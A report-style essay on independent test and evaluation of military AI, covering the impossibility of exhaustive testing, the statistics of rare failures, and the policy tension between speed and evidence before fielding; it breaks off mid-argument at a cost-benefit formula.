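# Independent Test and Evaluation of Military AI as an Alternative to Exhaustive Testing and Untested Deployment

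## The argument and the terms it uses

In independent test and evaluation, people whom the developer does not control test a system, or check the developer's own tests, before anyone relies on it. Armed forces have long done this with aircraft, missiles and vehicles, and now have to work out how to do it with AI-enabled systems. These are weapons, vehicles and decision aids in which at least one function depends on a learned model or an autonomous decision routine. A learned model is software that gets its behaviour from training examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can test such a system in every situation it may face in war, but using it without testing it exposes soldiers and civilians to a risk that nobody has estimated. Independent evaluation is one proposed alternative to both.

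Suppose a brigade receives a small drone that searches a road with a camera, marks the vehicles it classifies as military and shows them to an operator as possible targets. The manufacturer says the drone is 95 per cent accurate, and the commander must decide whether to use it.

That figure settles less than it seems to. Say it means that the software flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and correctly passes over 95 per cent of civilian ones. On a road with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military, the drone will flag 19 of the 20. It will also flag 49 of the 980 civilian vehicles. The operator then has 68 marked vehicles on the screen, and only about 28 per cent of them are real targets. On a stretch of front with almost no civilian traffic, the same software would be right nearly every time. (These numbers are invented, but the effect is not.)

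Real-world performance also varies with conditions. Air Force Times reported in 2026 on the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may well do better, but a buyer would still want a separate figure for bad weather. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, has no obvious reason to understate what they can do. He told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front, because the rest are camouflaged.

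The commander also cannot rely on the software's own confidence score. In 2021 the US Air Force tested an experimental target-recognition program that had done well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile. Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* that the program then had to find several missiles, using data from a different sensor at a different angle. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence score was 90 per cent.

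The commander needs to know how often the drone makes each kind of mistake in the places and weather where the brigade will fly it. The commander also needs to know its operating envelope, meaning the stated conditions in which it is approved for use, and what it does outside them. Other things the commander needs to know are how operators behave once false alarms fill the screen and whether the delivered software is the version that the testers flew. Karen Gibson, a retired general who once ran intelligence for US Central Command, put responsibility for a lethal strike on a commander, not on a machine or a software engineer. It matters who ran the tests, because that commander will rarely be able to run them personally.

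### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, evaluation and the fielding decision, which people conflate in everyday speech. Testing produces data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation judges that data against stated criteria. The fielding decision is the choice to put the system into use, made after weighing the evaluation against need, cost and time. An authority outside the test organisation usually makes this decision.

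Testing the drone means flying it over 400 vehicles in the rain and recording how it classifies each one. Evaluation means concluding from those results that it flags too many buses in the rain to meet the agreed limit. A general might still send it to the front, for use only on dry days, because the brigade has nothing better. That is a fielding decision, and it may be right. The evaluator judges the drone but cannot veto its use.

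Somebody must also explain why a test range resembles the front before data from the range can support conclusions about the front. Richard and colleagues treat that explanation as the weak point for the newest systems. It forms part of an assurance case, a structured argument linking evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

Testing comes in two main kinds. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find and fix faults and to check the system against its specifications. Operational testing has typical users try the system under realistic conditions, to see whether it works for its mission. American law, as reproduced on the Pentagon's page *Title 10 US Code*, defines operational testing as a "field test, under realistic combat conditions" of equipment for use "by typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. For the drone, developmental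 testers would check that the camera can resolve a lorry from the specified height, while operational testers would give the drone to a tired infantry platoon and put out decoys.

*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study of the Department of the Air Force (DAF), explains that an aircraft traditionally had to pass developmental testing before it went on to operational testing, and returned to developmental testing if it failed. The study found no such clear line between the two stages for AI, because developers keep retraining a model after users have it.

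In the United States, developmental testing is mainly the job of the programme office that buys the system, its contractors and government test teams such as those of the Air Force Test Center. A developmental test office in the Pentagon's research and engineering branch writes guidance for them. Each service has its own agency for operational testing, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees these agencies, and this report calls the director's staff the Pentagon test office. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section, the President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress the reasons for any removal. Under another section, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, the director reports on major programmes to both the Secretary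 of Defense and the congressional defence committees, and decides how many units of a major new system the testers get. The U.S. Code also bars major weapon programmes from going beyond low-rate initial production until they have completed initial operational testing. The Pentagon test office has had its own rules for AI since it issued the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The Secretary cut the office's staff sharply in 2025.

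Independence here means that neither the developer nor the programme office controls the evaluators' budget, reporting line or choice of tests. The Pentagon test office has a good deal of independence by law, a government test team inside a programme has less, and a contractor's quality department has very little.

### The five premises

With these terms in place, the case for independent evaluation looks like this:

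1. Exhaustive testing is impossible. Nobody can test every combination of conditions and inputs that an AI-enabled system could meet.
2. Fielding without evidence is unacceptable. Whoever puts the system into use needs something from which to estimate its risk.
3. A limited set of well-chosen tests can yield usable evidence.
4. That evidence is credible only if someone independent produces it or checks it.
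5. No other method does the job alone. Candidates include mathematical proof, human supervision, the developer's own tests and runtime assurance, a design in which a simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex component when it nears a limit.

If all five hold, independent evaluation should stand between development and fielding.

People can disagree with different parts of this argument. A commander who is losing soldiers every day for lack of drones may reject the ban on fielding systems without evidence. A developer may think its own tests are credible, and an engineer who works on formal proof may expect proof to make most testing unnecessary.

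The problem with complete testing is also a problem for a small set of tests. The Pentagon's developmental test office explains on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that when a system has a very large number of possible states, testers can cover it only if they can describe how performance varies and so estimate the results between the points they tried. Physics lets them do that for an artillery piece. No comparable theory exists for machine learning, and small changes of input can produce chaotic changes of output. If the drone's behaviour may jump between one tested situation and the next, the commander might learn little from forty tests beyond how the drone behaves in those forty situations.

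The answer in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to search for the worst case with tests in which each result guides the choice of the next. Richard and colleagues narrow the claim instead, because they think the record can support statements about a bounded mission but not broad ones about a whole system. Either answer saves the argument only by making it more modest. Instead of concluding that "this drone is safe", testers could report something closer to "in daylight, on open roads, it made this many errors of this kind, and a determined search for worse ones found these".

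### What independent evaluation replaces

To call independent evaluation a substitute can mean two things, and only one of them is defensible.

Independent test and evaluation can replace the demand for complete testing. It gives a commander a smaller body of evidence, and a judgement of what that evidence supports from people who gain nothing from a good result. The commander might prefer proof that a drone will never target a school bus, but that proof was never available.

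Independent evaluation cannot replace the acceptance of risk. Even after the best evaluation, somebody still has to decide to use a drone knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Informed risk acceptance means that a named authority makes this decision knowing what testers have and have not shown. Fielding the system without evidence from which anyone could estimate its risk is blind risk acceptance. A brigade under attack might reasonably accept a drone with a high false-alarm rate, provided that it knows the rate and an operator decides when to fire. One speaker told the Academies' committee that an AI capability may perform so well that leaders will have to field it without fully trusting it. The committee also wanted to know who has the authority to accept each risk.

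Problems arise when people move from the first meaning to the second and treat a finished evaluation as if it had eliminated the risk. Richard and colleagues worry about a version of this, in which test results satisfy the process but give no good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. A commander with a certificate based on such results may be worse off than one who knows the drone is untested.

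### Who has argued this way

The argument has no single author, and its premises do not enjoy equal support.

The developmental test office comes closest to stating the whole argument. On an undated page, it calls comprehensive testing and fixed configurations "unrealistic" but says "the need for evaluation remains crucial". It wants testers to gather "independent T&E evidence" at the points in development where that evidence will reveal the most. The office does not explain there what would make the evidence independent. This omission matters because the office is itself part of the research and engineering branch.

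Its guidebook makes a more qualified claim than that exhaustive testing is "impossible". It says traditional comprehensive approaches are "no longer feasible for many AI components". The problem lies with machine learning, since AI that follows hand-written rules is "just software" to a tester. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* guidance, updated in January 2026, reaches a similar conclusion because of cost and geography, calling realistic live testing of the ministry's most advanced systems within the UK "not practical or affordable". A richer country with bigger test ranges could at least partly overcome those constraints, but it would still face the problem with machine learning.

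The case against fielding without evidence goes back at least to 2021 and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body set up by Congress. In NSCAI's chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the commissioners wrote that government must develop and field AI with "justified confidence", a term they took from an international standard on software assurance. They tied acceptable performance to accepting some risk, without asking for certainty, and left users to judge how much confidence is enough. They also called for "an entirely new type" of testing, but in their summary of the chapter they did not claim that exhaustive testing is impossible or that the testers must be independent.

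Two years later, the National Academies committee endorsed the commission's call for continuous testing in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). It quoted the commission as calling the older methods "inefficient" at providing assurance, though the commission's own summary uses the much harsher "not sufficient". On fielding, the committee leaned towards caution until the Air Force had more experience, but also recommended that it "field to learn" after rigorous initial tests. An official of the Pentagon test office asked the committee, "How much testing is enough?" Whether a limited set of tests is useful depends on the answer, and he had no settled method to offer for finding it. In 2023, the premise that limited testing can work was more a subject of research than an established finding.

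Independence is the oldest of these principles, but the one with the least argument behind it for AI specifically. Congress created the Pentagon test office in 1983 for weapons in general, and writers on AI have mostly adopted the principle from there. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes independent red teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its failures, in its 2024 advice on military AI testing. Other recommendations favor less separation. The Academies' committee concluded that AI testing needs "radically deeper continuous technical integration" among designers, testers and users, and CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends embedding operators with developers early on. A tester who spends two years beside the developers will understand the model far better than an outsider does, but may find it harder to give the model a failing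 result.

The support for the claim that no other method suffices alone is mostly indirect. The developmental test office presents formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a system, as a complement to physical testing. In its later guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense (2025) lists assurance case arguments, simulation, runtime assurance and adversarial testing together. This is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it, since people may combine methods for other reasons. The most direct statement came from the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose vehicle-safety team told the Academies' committee that no known formal method can demonstrate the "correctness" of AI. That was one company's briefing in 2023, and it covers only one of the alternatives, formal methods.

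In June 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". As Richard and colleagues quote it, the pledge does not specify who will do the testing or whom the testers will answer to.

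## Why exhaustive testing is impossible

### Counting the combinations

Testers of the drone that searches a road for military vehicles might list ten conditions that could affect it: light, rain, fog, season, altitude, camera angle, speed, terrain, traffic and camouflage. If they give each condition five levels, so that light might run from midday sun to a moonless night, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one run a minute, day and night, the testers would need about 18.6 years to try each combination once.

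Testing at five levels of fog covers fog only crudely, and it doesn't vary what is in the picture. A tiny image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. That number overstates the problem because nearly all of those images are static that no camera will ever record, but nobody can list the ones that a camera might record. Enemy soldiers add further variation when they choose, for example, where to park a lorry and what to cover it with.

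Testing also requires knowing the right answer for every run. Software testers call the source of these answers a test oracle. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article in a journal for professional testers, reports that a comprehensive oracle is often infeasible for machine learning. To know the right answers for the drone, a person has to place each vehicle on the road or go and look at it.

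Engineers call the set of all these combinations a system's state space. Some state spaces are small enough to test completely. Tate and Sparrow work at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organization that advises the Pentagon. In *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (2018), they give the example of very simple software, where testers can run every path through the program. For larger systems they describe a "state space explosion", in which the number of combinations grows beyond what testers can cover.

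Even when there are too many combinations to run, testers can skip most of them if they have good reason to think the skipped ones would have gone like the ones they ran. They can use a covering array, a set of runs chosen so that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once, which requires far fewer runs. They could also test a random sample of combinations and report a failure rate, which works well for common failures but badly for rare ones.

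### How many trials a rare failure needs

Let p be the probability that the drone makes some serious error on a single trial, such as marking a school bus as a troop carrier. The probability that it gets through one trial without the error is 1 − p, and the probability that it gets through n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A bad drone can therefore pass by luck. If the testers want a drone with failure rate p to have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing, they need (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

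n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this comes to roughly 3/p. The table assumes that the drone can fly over 400 vehicles a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Flying time with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | under a day | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 7.5 days | about 4,740 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 20.5 years | about 4.74 million |

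Testers who meet this standard say they have 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p. They mean that a drone with a failure rate of p or worse would pass such a test at most one time in twenty, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that the tested drone's failure rate is below p.

Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half. The probability that a drone with failure rate p fails at most once in n trials must be no more than 5 per cent, so (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that takes about 4,740 trials, compared with 2,995 when no failures are allowed. The testers have to choose this rule before they start. If they plan 2,995 trials and extend the test to 4,740 only after seeing one failure, the drone has two chances to pass, and one that fails 1 time in 1,000 will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time, which exceeds the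 5 per cent limit. If they stop at 2,995 trials with one failure, they can only claim a failure rate below about 1 in 630.

Testers can still measure common errors, since a drone can check 299 vehicles in less than a day. Rare errors matter when many drones are in use. If 1,000 drones each check 1,000 vehicles a day, an error rate of one in a million produces about one error a day.

The formula also holds only if the trials are independent, are run under the conditions in which the brigade will use the drone, and all use the same unchanged system. In practice, testers struggle to meet each of these requirements. For example, 299 video frames of one parked bus are much closer to one trial than to 299. Strictly speaking, testers must also restart the count after any software update.

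The conditions of use cause the most trouble, because the error rate can vary with them. Suppose the drone never makes the error on dry days and makes it once in every 100 trials in rain. If a tenth of the trials take place in rain, the overall rate will be 1 in 1,000, but a brigade that arrives for the wet season will get 1 in 100. For this reason, *CUBICS* (2026), a proposed method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant machine-learning components, works situation by situation instead of using a single overall rate. Testers then need enough trials in every situation, which increases the total number required.

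### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers worked out the consequences of this arithmetic long before modern machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical aviation requirement of a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that meets this requirement fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running a single copy would wait 1,141,550 years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten.

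Butler and Finelli also considered whether programmers could shorten testing by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improving trend. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after programmers had removed one bug and less than 0.0008 after they had removed six. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to that trend and extended it. They estimated that the program would meet the aviation requirement after programmers had removed 23 bugs, but that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

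Having several separately written versions of a program vote on each answer would also help a great deal if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. A brigade's drones will not even have separately written software. In another IDA study, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once across a whole force.

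One exception might matter for military decision aids. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time falls to 1.32 years if a system handles only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. They doubt that this helps much, because slower systems usually take longer over each input and testers still have to check every answer. A tool that proposes one battle plan a day would probably not qualify, even with a good enough simulation, because judging each plan takes longer than a tenth of a second.

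Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer with no prior knowledge, after watching a system run without failure for a time t₀, should put the probability of it surviving a further time t at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and only a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion further hours without failure must first watch the system run for a billion hours without one.

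Littlewood and Strigini also had data from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, its estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 units of running time to 1,054, while the total testing time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364. The testers had done almost twelve times as much testing for less than four times the reliability. This happens because testers find the frequent faults early and are left looking for the rare ones. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

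The most familiar estimates are for driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the zero-failure formula to calculate that the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they matched the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles. For an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating that the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. The safer the cars become, the longer it takes to measure their death rate, because there are fewer deaths to count.

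More common events require much less testing. Kalra and Paddock put the failure-free distance at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. The same 100 cars could drive 1.6 million miles in a month.

Most military AI fails often enough to make its error rate measurable. Butler and Finelli class anything that fails more than once in 1,000 hours as low reliability, and a drone that misclassifies 5 per cent of vehicles will make an error within minutes on a busy road. Testers can measure that rate in a day or two. Military requirements are also often looser than civil ones. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to a trade-off between sophisticated technology, which protects a crew from the enemy, and simple, conservative designs, which protect it from faults in its own equipment. The classic results rule out only the claim that testing alone has shown a disastrous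 error to be extremely rare.

### What earlier evidence can save

Testers usually know something about a system before the first trial, from its design or from similar products. Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge by stating a degree of belief in advance, called a prior, and updating it as results come in. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that earlier studies of driverless cars left out such knowledge. They expect its use to bring "substantial advantages" where the design gives strong reasons to expect safety.

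How much it saves depends on the prior. Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that the drone has no fault that could make it mark a school bus. To be cautious, the assessor also assumes that any such fault would cause errors at a rate only just above p, because a fault like that is the easiest to miss among those that matter. After n trials without a failure, the assessor's belief that the drone meets the target should be:

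θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

With a target of 1 in 1,000, an assessor who starts out 90 per cent sure needs 747 clean trials to reach 95 per cent, a quarter of the 2,995 in the table. One who starts at 50 per cent needs 2,943, almost as many as in the table, and one who starts at 95 per cent needs none. The comparison with the table is only rough, because the two kinds of 95 per cent do not mean quite the same thing.

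The reduction in testing comes entirely from the starting belief, which somebody has to justify. Littlewood and Strigini describe a system that needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but whose owners will pay for only 1,000 hours of testing. An observer can accept that system only by more or less believing the million-hour figure beforehand. A developer's good record helps less than one might hope. If a development method has worked on all of ten previous projects, an observer who began with no opinion should give it an 11 in 12 chance of working on the next, or about 92 per cent, which is far too low to support a claim about one in a million.

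It is also hard to justify 90 per cent confidence in a learned model before testing. A bridge designer knows roughly what load a bridge will carry before anyone builds it. Tate and Sparrow say that no comparable engineering science exists for autonomous systems, except perhaps for the simplest missions. A designer cannot predict from an algorithm and its training data how well the resulting model will perform.

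A cautious prior can even increase the amount of testing required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) includes a comparison that assumes a fleet of driverless cars has already had 43 fatal accidents. A conservative Bayesian method then requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods to support the same claim, and even the others require a prohibitive number. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that, under some conservative priors, no amount of failure-free running after a single failure is enough to reach the required confidence. The drone's assessor would be in that position after the drone marked one school bus, because that would prove the fault exists, and the only failure rate the assessor had allowed for a faulty drone was above the target rate.

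### No weapon was ever tested exhaustively

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic and still object that exhaustive testing is also impossible for conventional weapons. Nobody has ever fired a howitzer in every combination of wind, temperature, charge and barrel wear. Sparrow and colleagues themselves note that the Department of Defense fields explosives once analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, although nobody can test for odds that low. The sceptic could conclude that the impossibility of exhaustive testing is no more a reason to worry about drones than about hand grenades.

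Exhaustive testing was impossible for earlier military systems too, but with AI, testers can infer less from the cases they test about the cases they skip.

Tate and Sparrow use a car tyre as an example. A tyre has to cope with bends, ice, water, heat and many kinds of road. Nobody could test every combination, but engineers don't need to, because they know from physics which conditions matter and how grip varies with each. If a tyre grips well at 10 degrees and at 20 degrees, it will grip at 15. Filling in results between test points is called interpolation, and testers use a branch of statistics called design of experiments to choose the fewest points that allow it. The armed forces have relied on this method for weapons with larger and larger state spaces.

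Tate and Sparrow say that testing at selected points works only if testers know which variables matter and there are not too many of them. Performance must also change smoothly between the test points, or testers must know in advance roughly where to look for sudden changes.

Some automated systems meet these conditions. Sparrow and colleagues cite anti-lock brakes, which respond when one easily understood sensor reading crosses a threshold. They say traditional testing works for such systems because the state space has few dimensions, meaning only a few things vary. A robot that stops whenever an object comes within two metres can probably be tested the same way, even if it is marketed as AI.

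The contrast between AI and older weapons is less sharp than it seems, because missiles and aircraft have carried ordinary software for decades. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that testers cannot assume continuity in software, where failures come from obscure combinations of events rather than from too much of an identifiable stress. A program can handle every number up to 32,767 correctly and crash on 32,768. Interpolating between test results was therefore already unreliable long before drones used neural networks.

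But that older software is much easier to test, because people wrote it line by line and other people can read it. Testers can check which lines and branches their tests have exercised, and they can start from a disaster and work backwards to the conditions that would cause it. Neither technique carries over well to learned models. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* calls line and branch coverage inadequate for machine learning. One reason is that a single photograph may exercise nearly every line of the drone's classifier. Working backwards also fails because, according to Tate and Sparrow, nobody can generally identify which inputs to a deep learning network would lead to a given output.

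AI also makes testers responsible for a risk that armies have tried to reduce by selecting and training soldiers. A rifle's safety certificate covers such things as whether the rifle will explode when fired, but not the chance that a soldier will shoot a civilian with it. Tate and Sparrow argue that once a machine picks out the targets, avoiding civilians becomes a requirement on the machine, and someone has to produce evidence that it will almost never get this wrong. Showing that an error is that rare takes millions of trials.

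### Where interpolation breaks down for learned models

A classifier like the drone's takes in thousands of pixel values and outputs a label. Training places the boundaries between labels wherever they best fit the examples. No physical law determines where a boundary runs between one example and the next, so two images that look identical to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The Pentagon's developmental test office warns about these chaotic changes, and testers can search for them. One technique, DeepTest, alters the brightness, contrast or rotation of ordinary images to find versions that the model gets wrong. If DeepTest finds none, testers know that the alterations it tried caused no errors, but they still know little about how the model will handle other alterations.

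This argument is easy to overstate, because a model's average performance may change smoothly even when its individual answers do not. If the drone's accuracy over hundreds of vehicles fell steadily as fog thickened, testers could reasonably fit a line to the results, but they could not use it to predict how the drone will classify one particular bus. Both IDA papers also argue from the general nature of these systems and report no experiments of their own. Tate and Sparrow say only that their conditions for interpolation "will generally not all be true" of autonomous systems, so someone has to check which conditions fail for any given system.

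AI systems can also fail on unfamiliar data. Sparrow and colleagues imagine a classifier that learned what a cat is from pictures of house cats and tigers. It will probably do badly with cougars, even though its code and design contain no errors. The Air Force program that did badly with a new sensor and angle looks like a real example. Rare objects are especially difficult because developers have few examples for training and testing. They often reuse the same ones, so each test set looks much like the last, and a good score may show only that the model recognises those examples.

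Enemies make sampling harder still. To draw a fair sample, testers must know what population they are drawing from, and Sparrow and colleagues think that testers of autonomous systems probably will not know this, "even in the absence of an adversary". An adversary deliberately chooses the situations the system will face. Suppose the drone misses one lorry in 1,000 because of an unusual pattern on a camouflage net. Once the other side discovers this, it can put the same net on every lorry, and the drone will miss nearly all of them even though its software has not changed. Enemies have always adapted, for example by dropping flares to draw off heat-seeking missiles. An engineer who knows that a missile follows heat can anticipate flares, but nobody can inspect a trained network and list everything that would fool it.

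Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers can never try even a representative sample of the combinations an autonomous system could face. That may be right for a machine that plans its own missions in unknown territory, but it seems too strong for a drone that classifies vehicles on open roads in daylight, because testers can describe those conditions reasonably well and sample from them.

Exhaustive testing is impossible even for tyres, so the premise needs restating. When a system depends on a learned model with many inputs, testers cannot cover all the situations it will meet, and they have no general theory for predicting its behaviour in the ones they skip. They can measure how often common errors occur in the conditions they sample, but testing alone cannot establish that a disastrous error is extremely rare, or how the system will behave in untested conditions, including any an enemy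 has since invented. The premise does not cover systems that respond to one or two simple sensor readings, which testers can treat much like any other equipment.

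## Fielding without evidence, and refusing to field

Testers cannot cover every situation, so anyone who fields an AI-enabled system accepts some risk. The second premise allows for that and rules out only blind risk acceptance, in which nobody has the evidence to estimate the risk.

Suppose two brigades receive the same road-searching drone. One commander has a test report showing that the drone flags 5 per cent of civilian vehicles on dry days and 15 per cent in rain. The other has only the manufacturer's claim of 95 per cent accuracy. Both use the drone because they have nothing better, and on the first dry day it makes the same mistakes for both. But the first commander can ground it when it rains, and will know that something has changed if it starts flagging 15 per cent of civilian vehicles on a dry day. The second commander doesn't know how often the drone normally flags civilian vehicles,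 so cannot tell whether it is malfunctioning.

The idea that test evidence should decide whether military AI is fielded has critics on opposite sides. The Pentagon's current leaders think waiting for evidence often does more harm than the mistakes it prevents, while the Red Cross and many governments think some weapons are too unpredictable to use at all.

### The case for speed

Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, wrote in the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. He told officials to get the newest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and to make this a main criterion when buying models. He also ordered the creation of a "Barrier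 Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

His wording on testing is ambiguous. He wanted to "eliminate blockers to" a list that included data sharing and "test and evaluation and certification", which could mean removing obstacles to testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so he probably counted testing among the obstacles.

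A serious argument behind this is that delay kills people too. A brigade waiting six months for a well-tested drone sends soldiers down the road to scout in the meantime. Hegseth asked officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In a January speech at SpaceX, he called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable, NPR reported in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

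Commercial models also improve so quickly that a long test can leave the armed forces with a well-understood model that makes more mistakes than its untested successor. If new software for the drone really flagged half as many civilian cars, every month of testing would keep the worse version in the air and put more civilians at risk. Hegseth also wanted to put AI in operators' hands, gather their feedback "within days not years" and send out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". An army that did this well might learn more than one that tested slowly on a range, because it would learn from the real enemy.

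These arguments depend on facts about particular systems. The new software might perform better on the developer's data but worse on the brigade's road, as the Air Force's target-recognition program did when its testers changed the sensor and the angle. Delay harms a unit under fire every day, whereas a unit that may have to fight in three years could spend some of that time testing. Errors also differ in severity, since a bad meeting summary wastes an afternoon and a bad target can kill a family. Hegseth's strategy covers units in both situations, and it covers both GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to three million staff, and Agent Network, which he wanted to support everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

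The 30-day deadline does leave time for some testing. If it applied to the drone and testers got ten of those days, they could run 4,000 trials at 400 vehicles a day. If there were no failures, they could rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,300, which would be useful evidence about common errors. But the strategy does not reserve any days for testers. Hegseth ordered officials to measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and what they do for the mission, but he did not tell anyone to track error rates.

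### What the board could waive

The board cannot waive the statute that requires major weapon programmes to complete initial operational testing before full production. But a cheap drone or a software tool may never count as a major programme, and most of the rules specific to AI, such as those in the Pentagon test office's AI manual, are the department's own policy.

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing. Senior officials review most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised systems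 that defend bases and ships. The 2023 revision kept this structure and tied it to the department's ethical principles for AI.

The directive already let the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The strategy adds a board that meets every month to look for requirements to waive. Hegseth assigned the under secretary for research and engineering to set it up. Since August 2025, that under secretary has also overseen the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads AI adoption. The developmental test office is also part of the research and engineering branch. The official responsible for the pace of adoption can therefore decide which non-statutory tests are barriers to it.

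### Letting competition and combat decide

In September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, an effort to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. He named it after the battle of 1415 in which English archers with longbows beat a larger French army. (The English had by then been shooting longbows at the French for about seventy years, so the weapon was hardly untested.)

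The project's two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a 19 October letter reported by the trade publication MeriTalk that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They also promised that nobody would declare the systems "ready on paper". West and Strasiser clearly want evidence, and a commander may learn more from a good exercise with real troops than from a contractor's laboratory report.

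But a competition shows which of five drones is best, and all five may be bad at telling buses from troop carriers. If the organisers score hits on targets and put no civilian traffic on the range, the winner could be the drone that flags everything as a target. Combat would expose some of these faults, but only after they had harmed people. West and Strasiser did not specify when operational testing would begin.

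Pentagon officials have set other dates. Brandi Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which they planned to send guidance to the joint force by 4 December, consult Congress by the end of the year and nominate a commander by 7 January. They want the command to start work by 1 October 2027. They wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation they need, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The milestones Vincent lists concern organisation, careers and legal authority, and do not include any tests.

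### When skipping a test makes sense

Simple arithmetic can show when advocates of speed are right. Let p be the chance that a system has a serious defect, and d the chance that a test finds the defect if it exists. Let L be the loss avoided by finding the defect in time, and C the expense of the test plus any harm from the delay.

Without a test, the expected loss is p × L. With a test, people pay C and still suffer the loss when the system has a defect that the testers miss, so the expected loss is C + p × (1 − d) × L. Testing pays when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

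p × d × L > C

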